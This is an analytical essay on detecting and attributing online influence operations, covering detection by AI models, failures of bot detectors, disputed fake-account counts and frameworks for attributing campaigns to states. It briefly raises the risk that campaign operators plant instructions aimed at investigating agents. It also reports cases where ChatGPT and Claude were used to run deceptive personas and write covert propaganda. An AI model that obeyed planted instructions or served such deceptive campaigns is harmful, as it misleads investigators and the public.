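Work on cyberattacks suggests that a model's knowledge is a poor measure of its ability to investigate. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and contrasts two of them. In one, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. In the other, models had to sort through raw material, search for context and write a report, as analysts do. None of the models described complex attackers or wrote reports well enough for analysts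 to accept.

The review also found that more than 20 of the studies raised concerns about hallucination, the invention of false details, but only one had measured it in a complete system for open-source investigation. That system had a hallucination rate of 4%, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce. Even at that rate, a case file with 50 independent statements would contain two hallucinations on average and have about a 13% chance of containing none.

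All the agents in the review were tested only under benign conditions. This is a serious gap for work on covert campaigns, because the agent has to read posts written by the campaign's operators, who could plant false clues or instructions aimed at the agent.

### When the explanation sounds right

*LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) provides some evidence of how convincing a wrong explanation can be. A model searched 1.26 million posts for manipulative narratives. Most of the posts were in German and from around Germany's 2025 election. A human rater then judged 100 posts that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, without seeing its decisions. The rater judged 66 of the flagged posts and about six of the unflagged posts to be manipulative.

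The reported recall of 0.92 applies to a sample in which the model had flagged half the posts. If the model flagged a tenth of all posts, the same results would imply a recall of about 0.55.

In a second stage, the rater saw the model's decisions and reasons, and accepted the reasoning in 95.5% of cases. The rater rejected only nine explanations, even though their blind judgment had differed from the model's on about 40 posts. So in at least roughly 31 cases, the rater accepted the reasoning for a conclusion they had not reached on their own.

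In one of these posts, a user wrote that they would vote for a party only if its program included "remigration". The model's explanation was that the slogan signalled a threat to identity and matched a known propaganda theme. That is a fair description of the slogan, but a private citizen can hold the same view, and nothing in the post showed that the user belonged to a campaign.

This result shows that checking whether an explanation makes sense is a poor way to catch errors. It doesn't prove that the explanations changed anyone's mind, because it comes from one rater, who was assessing whether the reasoning was coherent. A score of 0.6 at least indicates some doubt, but a well-written paragraph can describe a weak case as confidently as a strong one.

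Tseng and colleagues argue that automation bias will fall if an agent has to justify each finding as a case of a named technique, but they did not test this. A case file does have one advantage over a bare score, because the analyst can rerun its queries. To benefit, the analyst needs the queries, the accounts they returned and the complete list of hypotheses the agent tried. If an agent tests 14 hypotheses and reports only the three that worked, the analyst can't tell how much of the pattern is due to chance.

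The order of the work also matters, so an analyst could examine a sample of the accounts and record a provisional judgment before reading the agent's explanation, as the rater did in the blind stage. Similarly, when Meta leaves the final decision on suspected terrorist accounts to a person, the value of that step depends on whether the person examines the accounts or only the model's description of them. Reading the accounts takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve it for claims that a removal or public accusation would depend on.

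## Judging whether a coordinated group is deceptive

Suppose a detector has shown convincingly that 200 accounts act together. They could be a troll farm, a fan club, or political party volunteers who repost the leader's messages within minutes of a prompt from headquarters. The volunteers may well be the most closely synchronized. To tell these groups apart, an analyst has to find out whether the people behind the accounts are who they claim to be.

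Researchers have made much less progress on judging whether a coordinated group is deceptive than on finding coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) reports "only limited results" from earlier attempts to distinguish authentic coordination from inauthentic, or harmless from harmful. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating exceptional coordination as a sign of malice. Others check whether the group spreads propaganda, but many people spread propaganda sincerely. Looking for automation doesn't help much either, because earlier studies found little or no correlation between coordination and automation.

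The method used by Cinelli and colleagues also cannot separate fake accounts from keen party members, although the paper's title includes the word "inauthentic". The researchers collected 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 UK general election, partly through hashtags such as #VoteLabour and #BackBoris. They classed an account as coordinated if it had at least one of the strongest 1% of ties. These accounts retweeted faster than others and drew in slightly more users.

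### The evidence an analyst gathers

An analyst looks for contradictions between what accounts claim about themselves and what the evidence shows. An anonymous account makes few claims to check, and withholding a name is not the same as giving a false one.

| Evidence | Can software collect it? | Can it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen profile photo | Usually, by searching for copies of the image | Often, if the person in the photo denies any connection |
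| AI-generated photo | Sometimes, with errors | No, because people also use such photos for privacy |
| False location | Platforms can check internet addresses; outsiders have only clues such as posting times | Rarely, because people travel, emigrate and use proxies |
| Shared devices or registration details | Yes, but only on the platform's side | It can show that one person or office runs the accounts, but not that they mislead anyone |
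| Account history | Yes, where old names and posts survive | Only if the changes have no plausible innocent explanation |
| Links to an earlier network | Yes, with good records of that network | No, because real users also interact with fake accounts |

Most of these clues need interpretation. For example, an account that claims to be American and posts at around 4 a.m. every day deserves a closer look, but its owner may work nights. *(Don't) Blame it on the Bots* (2025), by Graphika, a company that investigates online campaigns, lists this pattern along with frequent name changes and a high share of reposts, and warns that such signs can't reliably identify inauthentic accounts on their own.

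Some account histories are harder to explain innocently. Grégoire describes "Rita Storen", supposedly a journalist, whose articles appeared at times ending in 9, with no apparent break for sleep. Scheduling software could explain the times, so investigators still had to ask whether the journalist existed. The news site Rappler found fan pages that had imitated K-pop idols to gain followers, then changed their names and photos in a coordinated way to support a shared narrative. One fan might do that, but unconnected fans would have little reason to do it together.

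Investigators often combine several weak signs. In an investigation published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz traced a network of Facebook profiles friendly to the Fidesz party. It started from three Pages that a reader had flagged, then looked at the users who commented on, liked or shared suspicious accounts' posts. It listed 87 profiles that met at least three of its criteria. One criterion was that the profile dated from 2025 and had begun posting publicly only in the previous two months.

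Software could apply such a rule to millions of profiles. But a real supporter who joined Facebook to argue about politics would meet that criterion too, and a search that follows political friendships will turn up real supporters. The result depends heavily on which other criteria people choose and how many they require.

### The "Resisters" protest

A network can be deceptive even when many of the people involved with it are not. One of the Pages Facebook removed on July 31, 2018 was "Resisters", which had created an event for a protest in Washington against a white supremacist rally that August. Its administrators had persuaded five legitimate Pages to co-host the event. About 2,600 users were interested, and more than 600 said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event along with the Page.

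The case against the Page began with links to an earlier network. An account that Facebook had attributed to Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) and disabled in 2017 had shared one of the Page's events. An IRA account had also been an administrator of the Page, but only for seven minutes. A senior Facebook official called this "interesting but not determinative", according to KQED's *Facebook Says It Removed Pages Involved in Deceptive Political Influence Campaign*. The links helped investigators find the other accounts. Gleicher also reported that the operators had hidden behind VPNs and internet phone services and paid third parties to run their ads.

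None of this evidence concerned the people organizing the protest. WGBH's *Impact of Facebook's False Posts Is Difficult to Measure* (2018) reports that, according to Mark Lance of the activist group Shut It Down D.C., they had been planning it since June, at first offline and through personal networks. Another group, Smash Racism DC, said that local organizers had filled the event page with their own messages, graphics and videos. Facebook emailed organizers about the removal, but The Outline reports that the event had disappeared by the time they read the message.

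Facebook said the legitimate Pages had "unwittingly helped build interest" in the protest. The people running those Pages may not have known who ran "Resisters", but the digital rights group EFF (2018) objected that their opposition to the rally was deliberate and that Facebook had given them no chance to show that they were involved.

Facebook was probably right to remove the Page but wrong to remove the event, which a co-host could have taken over. In 2010, the administrator of an Egyptian protest page had used a false name, and Facebook let the page stay up once another administrator stepped in. EFF wanted platforms to hear from users before removing their content. That would have helped in this case, but it would also warn the operators of a covert network that investigators had found them.

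EFF also had to correct its article, because Facebook had not attributed the accounts to any group or country. Readers easily take "inauthentic" to mean "Russian", and that confusion did more damage in the case of Hamilton 68.

### Hamilton 68

In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched the Hamilton 68 dashboard, which summarized what more than 600 Twitter accounts were posting without naming them. According to ASD's *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the team chose networks that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations, and an algorithm picked the most influential accounts in them. The team did not review every account individually because it wanted to study the networks as a whole.

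The Hamilton 68 dashboard's list of accounts deliberately mixed three kinds of users. The German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes them as accounts probably controlled by Russian government operations, "patriotic" pro-Russia users with loose or no ties to the government, and people these accounts had influenced. It also explains that the dashboard "does not 'track bots'".

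Many journalists and politicians nevertheless treated it as a tracker of Russian bots. In 2018 the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo called for publication of a Republican memo about FBI surveillance. Two leading Democrats in Congress wrote that accounts linked to Russian influence operations had helped the hashtag. A Twitter employee tried to dissuade a third, Senator Richard Blumenthal, from publishing a letter with a similar claim, because the company didn't believe the accounts were bots, but he published it anyway.

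Twitter's staff had examined the data themselves. In internal emails quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being ...". He recommended saying so publicly, but colleagues worried about the political risk of a dispute with ASD, and the company kept quiet.

ASD replied that it had never called the accounts Russian bots, had always acknowledged that some belonged to real users, and had repeatedly corrected reporters. It also pointed to data Twitter released about a year after the hashtag campaign, in which accounts that Twitter linked to foreign operations had mentioned #ReleaseTheMemo more than 5,000 times. But ASD had judged at the time that Russian-linked actors were probably "a very, very small percentage" of the engagement. The campaign could therefore have been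 overwhelmingly American with some Russian support.

The reply is fair as far as ASD's published explanations go, but it doesn't settle what counted as an error. ASD's team had estimated that up to 2% of the accounts, or about 12 out of 600, might be irrelevant to influence operations. An American who sincerely and frequently shared Russian media stories counted as relevant, so the list could be 98% accurate by the team's standard even if far more than 2% of the accounts were neither Russian nor bots. ASD had a decent reason for withholding the names, which was partly to protect real users, but doing so also prevented outsiders from checking who was on the list.

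### The trouble with bot detectors

Other researchers tried to count bots directly, many of them with Botometer, an Indiana University tool that scored Twitter accounts by how much they resembled known bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested it in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020). For three months, they tracked the scores of 4,134 English and German accounts already known to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and changed over time, so even a cautious cut-off mistook some people for bots and some bots for people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that many social scientists were unknowingly making the same errors.

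Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, the tool's developers, addressed such problems in *Botometer 101* (2022) by encouraging researchers to compare the distribution of scores between groups of accounts and to be careful with cut-offs. This makes sense for comparing two hashtags, say, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular account is fake.

Graphika cites another test in which Botometer classified about half the members of the US Congress and 18% of Reuters journalists as bots. Politicians' staff often post scheduled announcements for them, which may explain part of the Congress result.

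Later work suggested that the problem went beyond one tool. Chris Hays, Zachary Schutzman and colleagues at MIT traced the high accuracy of bot detectors to limitations in their training data, according to SoS-VO's *Study Finds Bot Detection Software Isn't as Accurate as It Seems*. Researchers had trained detectors on hand-labelled accounts from particular settings, such as spam or politics, and assumed the detectors would recognize similar bots elsewhere. Schutzman told MIT Sloan that the datasets were not varied enough for that.

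People also mean different things by "bot". *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) notes that companies, researchers and journalists use slightly different definitions, so they disagree about the size of the problem. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) finds that people use the term loosely for chatbots, networks of hijacked computers and accounts run partly by people. Even a perfect bot detector would not measure deception. It would flag an honestly described account that posts automatic earthquake alerts, and it would miss a paid troll who types every post by hand and can deceive thousands of people.

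Many academics have since moved from classifying single accounts to looking for coordinated groups. Commercial firms still publish estimates of how many accounts are fake, and news outlets still report those estimates.

### Disputed counts in Nepal and Norway

In October 2025 the Israeli company Cyabra published an analysis of the previous month's youth-led protests in Nepal. It classed 34% of a sample of 3,685 profiles on X as inauthentic. The headline of Satyal's *Coordinated fake social media accounts drove Nepal's Gen Z protest* (2025) made a much stronger claim than the article, which noted that genuine users drove most of the activity. Some social media users later claimed that fake profiles or foreigners had orchestrated the protests.

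Ray (2025), in *Cyabra report on Nepal Gen Z protest comes under scrutiny*, collected Nepali experts' objections. Cyabra had not defined "fake" or "inauthentic" or released a list of accounts that others could check. Its examples were three screenshots of anonymous posts. Rajib Subba, a cybersecurity researcher and former senior police officer, pointed out that people in Nepal may hide their names to protect their jobs or their safety. It was also unclear whether Cyabra had found a coordinated network or only many separate accounts.

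Cyabra's own figures also cast doubt on its claim that the fake profiles had a disproportionately powerful role. The 1,288 accounts received about 164,000 of 1.4 million interactions, or roughly 127 each, which is about a quarter of the average for the other accounts.

Any estimate of how many profiles are fake depends heavily on the software's error rates. Cyabra's *Stock Market Manipulation Report* puts the accuracy of its technology above 90%. If the software correctly classified 90% of fake accounts and 90% of real ones, a result of 34% would mean that about 30% of the profiles were really fake. But the software might be less familiar with Nepali politics and language. If it therefore wrongly flagged a quarter of real users in Nepal, while still catching 90% of fake accounts, the same result would mean that only about 14% were fake, and nearly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

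A case from Norway provides direct evidence of false positives. In August 2025, less than a month before Norway's general election, Cyabra reported that 269 fake profiles on X were targeting Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre, and linked to 12 example posts. Reporters for the fact-checking site Faktisk.no looked up the accounts and found that at least four belonged to real people (*Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM*). One was Chris Vonholm, who used his own name and picture and confirmed that he had called Støre a "pathetic little man". Cyabra did not answer the reporters' questions.

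Twelve examples is a small sample. If Cyabra had picked them at random, four mistakes would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. But companies normally choose examples they find convincing, so it is worrying that a third of these were wrong.

Firms also call accounts "inauthentic" for reasons other than false identity. In December 2025, Rolling Stone reported on the company Gudea's analysis of online arguments about Taylor Swift's latest album. Gudea found that 3.77% of users behaved atypically and produced more than a quarter of the discussion. It defined inauthentic accounts as those that distort the conversation, for example through automated posting or repeated messages, so a very determined real person could also fit the definition.

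Gudea had classed much of the criticism as authentic, including complaints about cultural appropriation. But many readers took the coverage to mean that bots had manufactured the backlash, according to *A vague study on Nazi bots created chaos*, a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox. That suggestion angered some of them because Black women had made many of the criticisms.

Such estimates still appear in election coverage. On the day of the November 2026 US midterms, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported a company's finding that in the Georgia governor's race, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classed as inauthentic at the peak, which included debate week. Graphika argues that inauthentic accounts rarely drive a conversation and more often join one that influential real people have started. That fits the Nepali figures,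 though Graphika also sells investigations, so it has an interest in arguing that counting bots isn't enough.

### Should people keep this judgment?

These cases support some of the reasons for leaving the decision to people. Someone who knows Nepal is more likely to understand why a protester would hide their name, or what a local hashtag means. Someone also has to decide whether the definition of "inauthentic" should cover anonymous activists and very active fans. A model can apply the definition consistently, but whoever chooses it is deciding what kinds of speech a platform permits.

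Wrongly calling a group deceptive can also harm people other than those who lose their accounts. Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022) warn in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* that false accusations before an election can shift the debate or damage trust in the result.

The Norwegian errors, however, are partly an argument for more automation. A simple web search found Vonholm, and an AI agent could run the same search for every account before anyone published a number. Another of the four, an anonymous user called "Martin", took longer to identify. Reporters compared photos of his neighborhood with maps and satellite images, and found his name and address within an hour. At an hour per account, checking all 269 profiles would take one person about seven weeks. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment told Faktisk.no that deciding whether a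 single profile is a bot often requires manual work.

AI agents could probably speed up much of that work too, but their use should have limits. A system that routinely found the home addresses of a prime minister's anonymous critics would be more dangerous than one that miscounted bots. A platform can often avoid this by asking account holders to confirm their identity privately, though that still exposes people who have good reason not to trust the platform.

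People's judgments also vary. In a 2020 survey of people working on influence operations, a third named the lack of shared standards as an important concern. Smith and colleagues note that even respected researchers sometimes disagree. There seem to be no published figures on how often analysts agree about whether a network is authentic. The nearest comparison in the research on coordinated accounts is a kappa of 0.54 between two people sorting Chinese-language posts by topic, which is an easier task.

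A high rate of agreement between analysts can hide disagreement about which groups are deceptive, because most groups are innocent. Suppose two analysts examine the same 100 groups and each calls ten of them deceptive. If only five groups are on both lists, the analysts still agree on 90 of the 100 groups, even though each rejects half of the other's accusations.

An Indiana University study found that people overestimate how common bots are and tend to take those who disagree with them for bots, according to the Ukrainian outlet Texty's *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none", 2026). In one recent case, viral posts claimed that strikes on data centers of the Russian company Yandex had silenced bots supporting the German party AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found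 no notable decline in activity.

Professional analysts may resist this tendency better than the public, but they work for organizations that face political pressure. In 2017 Twitter told Senator Mark Warner that it had suspended 22 suspected Russian accounts and found possible links for 179 more. Warner called the review "frankly inadequate on every level". Twitter then set up a task force, which reviewed 2,500 accounts by hand and found 32 suspicious ones, 17 of them connected with Russia. Emails published by The Washington Times suggest that the staff stood by their findings internally, but the company was reluctant to contradict its critics in public. Replacing the analysts with a model would not remove that pressure, because executives would still choose the model's threshold and decide whether to publish the results.

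Botometer's failures are weak evidence about current models, which can read a profile's history, search for its photos and compare its claims with other sources. But nobody seems to have shown that these models can reliably tell deceptive groups from sincere ones. A useful test would include activists and fans who have proved their identities, as well as covert networks exposed by evidence such as leaked documents. A model and at least two analysts would judge the same groups without knowing each other's answers or which groups a platform had removed.

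## Judging who is behind a campaign and whether it matters

News reports about "Chinese bots" or a "Russian campaign" often merge four separate findings: where the accounts operate from, who runs them, who directs or pays for the work, and what effect it has. An investigator may find out where the accounts operate from within a day but never learn the other three.

| Finding | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
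|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet addresses, devices, language, working hours | Operators use proxies, and companies hire staff abroad |
| Operator | Registration records, reused websites, payments, internal documents | The person behind an account may be a subcontractor who knows little about the campaign |
| Sponsor | Contracts, leaked instructions, intercepted messages | A government can benefit from a campaign it did not order |
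| Effect | Views, press coverage, searches, official responses | The number of posts measures effort, not influence |

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, posed as Americans and generated posts against US data centers. OpenAI judged that the accounts "likely originated in China", which is a claim about location. OpenAI also described a Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues*. If a private company runs accounts and a provincial office pays for them, the claim that Beijing ordered the campaign needs separate evidence.

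### How precise an attribution can be

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sort the evidence for an attribution into three types. Technical evidence consists of traces such as internet addresses and website registrations. Behavioral evidence concerns the operators' methods, and contextual evidence concerns the content, its timing and the political situation. Investigators then assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether naming someone is proportionate and what might follow, such as a lawsuit or a diplomatic dispute.

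Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, tested this framework on campaigns about Ukraine. They distinguish four degrees of precision:

- People based in country X ran the operation.
- People associated with organization Y ran it, but it is unclear whether they were carrying out government policy.
- Organization Y ran it for country X.
- Identified individuals at organization Y ran it for country X.

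Login data may be enough to name a country, but connecting an organization to a government usually takes something like a procurement contract or secret intelligence, which outside researchers rarely have.

Contextual evidence is easier to get, but it is weak on its own. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) notes that contextual and behavioral evidence together help determine who might benefit from an operation. But many people can benefit from the same operation. For example, both Chinese AI companies and nearby residents who want lower electricity bills might gain if public opposition slowed the construction of American data centers.

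Investigators also have to say how sure they are of each finding. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a network operates from China. If it does, the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a particular company runs it, and if that is also true, a 70% chance that the company is working for the state. The probability that all three findings are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%, so a headline that reports them together as 95% certain greatly overstates the analyst's confidence.

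US intelligence agencies use "likely" for probabilities of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. Companies use the same words, usually without giving numbers. Confidence is separate from probability and describes the quality of the evidence. An analyst can think something very likely and still have low confidence in that estimate if it depends on one source.

States can also be involved to different degrees. For one campaign about corruption, Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that Russia's involvement fell within a range, "state-shaped to state-coordinated". These terms match a scale that the researcher Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. On that scale, a government shapes an operation by giving some support to the outsiders who control it, and coordinates it by also suggesting operational details.

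Investigators can even attribute a campaign to the wrong country. In 2019 Twitter moved 228 accounts in its public archive from a Russian operation to a Venezuelan one, after further investigation connected them to Venezuela with more confidence. Anyone who had used the earlier version to study Russian methods had been studying some Venezuelan accounts. Outsiders could use the correction because Twitter had published the data.

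French law requires less precision about the culprit but sets other conditions. The 2021 decree that created VIGINUM, the agency that monitors foreign digital interference, gives it four criteria:

- A foreign state or other foreign entity is directly or indirectly involved.
- The operation spreads claims of fact that are plainly inaccurate or misleading.
- The operators spread them deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means.
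- The claims are liable to harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

VIGINUM therefore doesn't have to prove which government gave an order, or that the operation changed anyone's mind. But the operation's claims must be inaccurate or misleading, which Meta's rule on CIB doesn't require.

### What X's takedown showed

In late August 2026, X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, on themes such as rising electricity prices, strain on the grid and data center companies profiting at consumers' expense. X said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules.

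By X's figures, one account in 1,000 was posting on the subject that made the news, but the headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* attached that subject to the whole farm. The article itself was more careful, noting that X had given no details about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other 199,800 or so accounts were doing.

Those other accounts matter for attribution. If they were promoting cryptocurrency scams and selling followers, the farm might be a business that rents accounts to anyone, and one customer might have rented the 200. If they were all posting about Taiwan, a political sponsor would be more plausible. X's statement fits either case.

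Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, welcomed the takedown as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, replied that platforms and outside researchers had done the same work for years. DiResta was a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In DiResta's experience, technical signals that only a platform can see might give Twitter confidence that a network operated from China, but they did not always establish who ran it, whether the Chinese government directed it, what it was for or whether it achieved anything.

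All four gaps apply to X's announcement. X could narrow them by giving the posts to outside researchers, as Twitter often did. The researchers could then look for the same operators on other platforms and measure how many people responded.

The announcement would also be hard to fit to the French criteria. X itself called the argument over data centers a legitimate debate, and TechRadar points out that real data support many of the concerns about electricity demand, so some of the posts may have been accurate.

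### Counting likes and counting conversation

Twitter's last such release before Elon Musk bought the company shows what the posts can add. On October 26, 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six inauthentic networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. The Stanford group and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, published their analysis six days later.

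The networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. According to DiResta, real Americans overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks were trying to enter.

Likes are an incomplete measure of influence because most people who read a post do nothing, and engagement figures can't show whether it persuaded them. The Information Professionals Association's *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments* makes this objection to *Unheard Voice*, a report on covert pro-Western campaigns, arguing that the report too readily implied the campaigns had little influence. The objection is a good reason not to write "no effect", but it is a weak reason to suspect a large effect when five in six tweets got no likes.

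Darren Linvill, Patrick Warren and their co-authors at Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign, to measure how much of a public conversation a planted story could take over. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Linvill and Warren explained the method in an interview, Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026).

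The researchers chose 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. One story was about a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, and nobody could pass on the story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore compare the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained a story's keyword before and after the story appeared. They also read a large sample of posts to check their interpretation of the counts.

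In the week after it appeared, a story about a purchase that never happened accounted for an average of about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy.

The 8% measures attention rather than belief, since someone who mocks or debunks the Cartier story also uses the keyword. The average could also hide large differences, since one story at 40% and ten at 4.8% would give the same result. The researchers needed well-documented stories with distinctive keywords, so stories that drew little attention may be missing from the 11. Even so, the 8% is much stronger evidence of an effect than a count of fake accounts, because the keywords were almost absent from the conversation beforehand.

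Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be as useful as changing what they think, partly because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. The study doesn't test whether any politician made that mistake.

Another difference is that the 2022 analysis counts reactions to posts from the operators' own accounts, while the Clemson study counts everyone's posts about the operators' story. A planted story could do well by the Clemson measure if one popular account picked it up, even if none of the fake accounts that posted it got any likes.

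Storm-1516's operators invented a story, placed it online and relied on influencers to spread it to communities that wanted to believe it. Members of those communities then repeated it on their own. A detector that looks for synchronized posting could easily miss a few influencers who write their own posts at different times, and might instead flag the sincere users who rushed to repost them. An investigator has a better chance of finding the operators by tracing the story to where it first appeared and asking who was paid to promote it.

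### Rating how far a campaign has spread

Few campaigns have a keyword as convenient as "Cartier". Investigators therefore often use the Breakout Scale, by which OpenAI placed the "International Burke Institute" in Category Three. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, defines six categories by where a campaign's material has spread:

1. One community on one platform
2. One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform
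3. Several communities on several platforms
4. Mainstream media
5. High-profile people, such as celebrities and political candidates
6. A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence

A researcher can apply the scale as soon as a campaign comes to light, without measuring changes in its targets' behavior. The scale also captures successes that a count of likes would not show. For example, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of Storm-1516's stories, which would be enough for Category Five.

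Oddly, however, the scale's wording places a campaign in Category Six even if its only post is a call for violence that nobody read. The scale suits campaigns that want a wide audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works less well for those that don't, such as the operation in which Claude ran more than 100 political personas. Those personas were meant to build relationships inside communities, and an operator can succeed at that without ever appearing in a newspaper.

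In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* applied the scale to two campaigns that had reached real news outlets. Nimmo, who designed the scale, now works on OpenAI's investigations team.

OpenAI gave the Russian campaign, which it called "Dark Clark", a rating of 5, its first at that level. The main evidence came from Peru. The operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

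Much of this came from reports the operators wrote for a superior, and OpenAI found that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The press coverage confirms that the event and the politician's reaction were real, but it is weaker evidence that the email caused the event. If the email did cause it, a school took "concrete action", and a strict reader of the scale could argue for a 6.

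The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the operation's social media comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US news site, where anyone can publish without review. Convincing an editor to publish an article is a bigger achievement, and a single rating for all the articles can't reflect that difference.

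### Staff who did not know whom they served

"Dark Clark" also shows how much the four findings can differ in precision. The location was fairly clear, because the users wrote mostly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. They ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona called Mia Clark. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI inferred the users controlled the center, rather than just observing it, partly because their reports discussed wages, hiring and firing.

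The center's employees in Latin America apparently did not know they worked for Russians. They did research in good faith and produced most of the center's original material. An analyst who checked their identities, locations and posting habits would have found them all genuine. The deception was about who employed them, and comparing accounts would not have revealed that.

OpenAI didn't name a sponsor. The users had asked about Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more than about any other Russian organization. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes this as evidence of a connection, not a firm attribution. Either an employee or a competitor of Politology might ask about it that often.

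The summary of a Radio Svoboda article, *"Темная Кларк" Кремля* ("The Kremlin's 'Dark Clark'"), goes beyond that limit by crediting "Russian intelligence services" with inventing Clark. That may turn out to be true, but OpenAI had not named any government agency.

### Who should name a state

Software can take over much of the work behind these findings. It can match website registrations and security certificates against those of earlier operations, count keywords as the Clemson researchers did, and follow a story from a Peruvian outlet to a Polish one. OpenAI's investigators already use AI agents to spot suspicious patterns and support open-source research. An agent could also assign most Breakout ratings up to Category Four, if someone has defined "community" and "mainstream media".

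Naming a state is different because governments may respond by imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats. Smith and colleagues expect organizations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge more of these decisions in court, where somebody has to be able to defend the finding and withdraw it if it is wrong. If some of the evidence is secret, the public can't check it and has to rely on an official who has seen it and whose reputation or job is at stake. A model can estimate the probability that a government was responsible, but it can't be held accountable for the finding.

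A reasonable objection is that people who name a state as the source of a campaign have political interests too. A senator had pressured Twitter's staff to find more Russians. Rogers praised X for exposing a suspected Chinese network, and at about the same time was leaking documents that she presented as proof of censorship by an earlier government center on foreign propaganda. DiResta answers that the center had sent 15 relevant tips to the research partnership DiResta helped run, that none included a request to censor anything, and that the partnership thought only nine were worth passing on to a platform. DiResta is defending their own work, but the full documents are public, so readers can check.

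The attribution framework includes a legal and ethical assessment that covers the protection of political and commercial interests and can lead an investigator to name nobody even when the evidence is good. The 2026 test of the framework was a joint project of a NATO-accredited center and a Ukrainian government center, and it dealt only with Russian operations. This does not make the findings false, but a campaign run by an ally would be a harder test of the framework's neutrality. The Stanford group did publish an investigation of covert operations by Pentagon-linked contractors.

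Giving the decision to a model would not remove these interests, since someone would still choose which states it could name. Separating the finding from the decision to announce it would help more. Before any official sees the case, analysts, with or without a model, could record a probability for each of the four findings and the evidence that would change their minds. An official who then names a state, or declines to, would have to explain any departure from that record to a court, a legislative committee or an outside reviewer with access to the secret evidence. Public versions of the record could omit sources and still state which findings rest on open data. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* quotes Pamment and Smith's argument that governments and companies need capable open-source researchers if they want their attributions to look apolitical.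 Those researchers need data from the platforms, and access has become more restricted since 2024.

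## What a machine flag does to the reviewer's judgment

Platforms have people review flags to catch the machine's mistakes. But a flag influences which accounts a reviewer looks at, how carefully they look and what they expect to find, so it can make those mistakes harder to catch.

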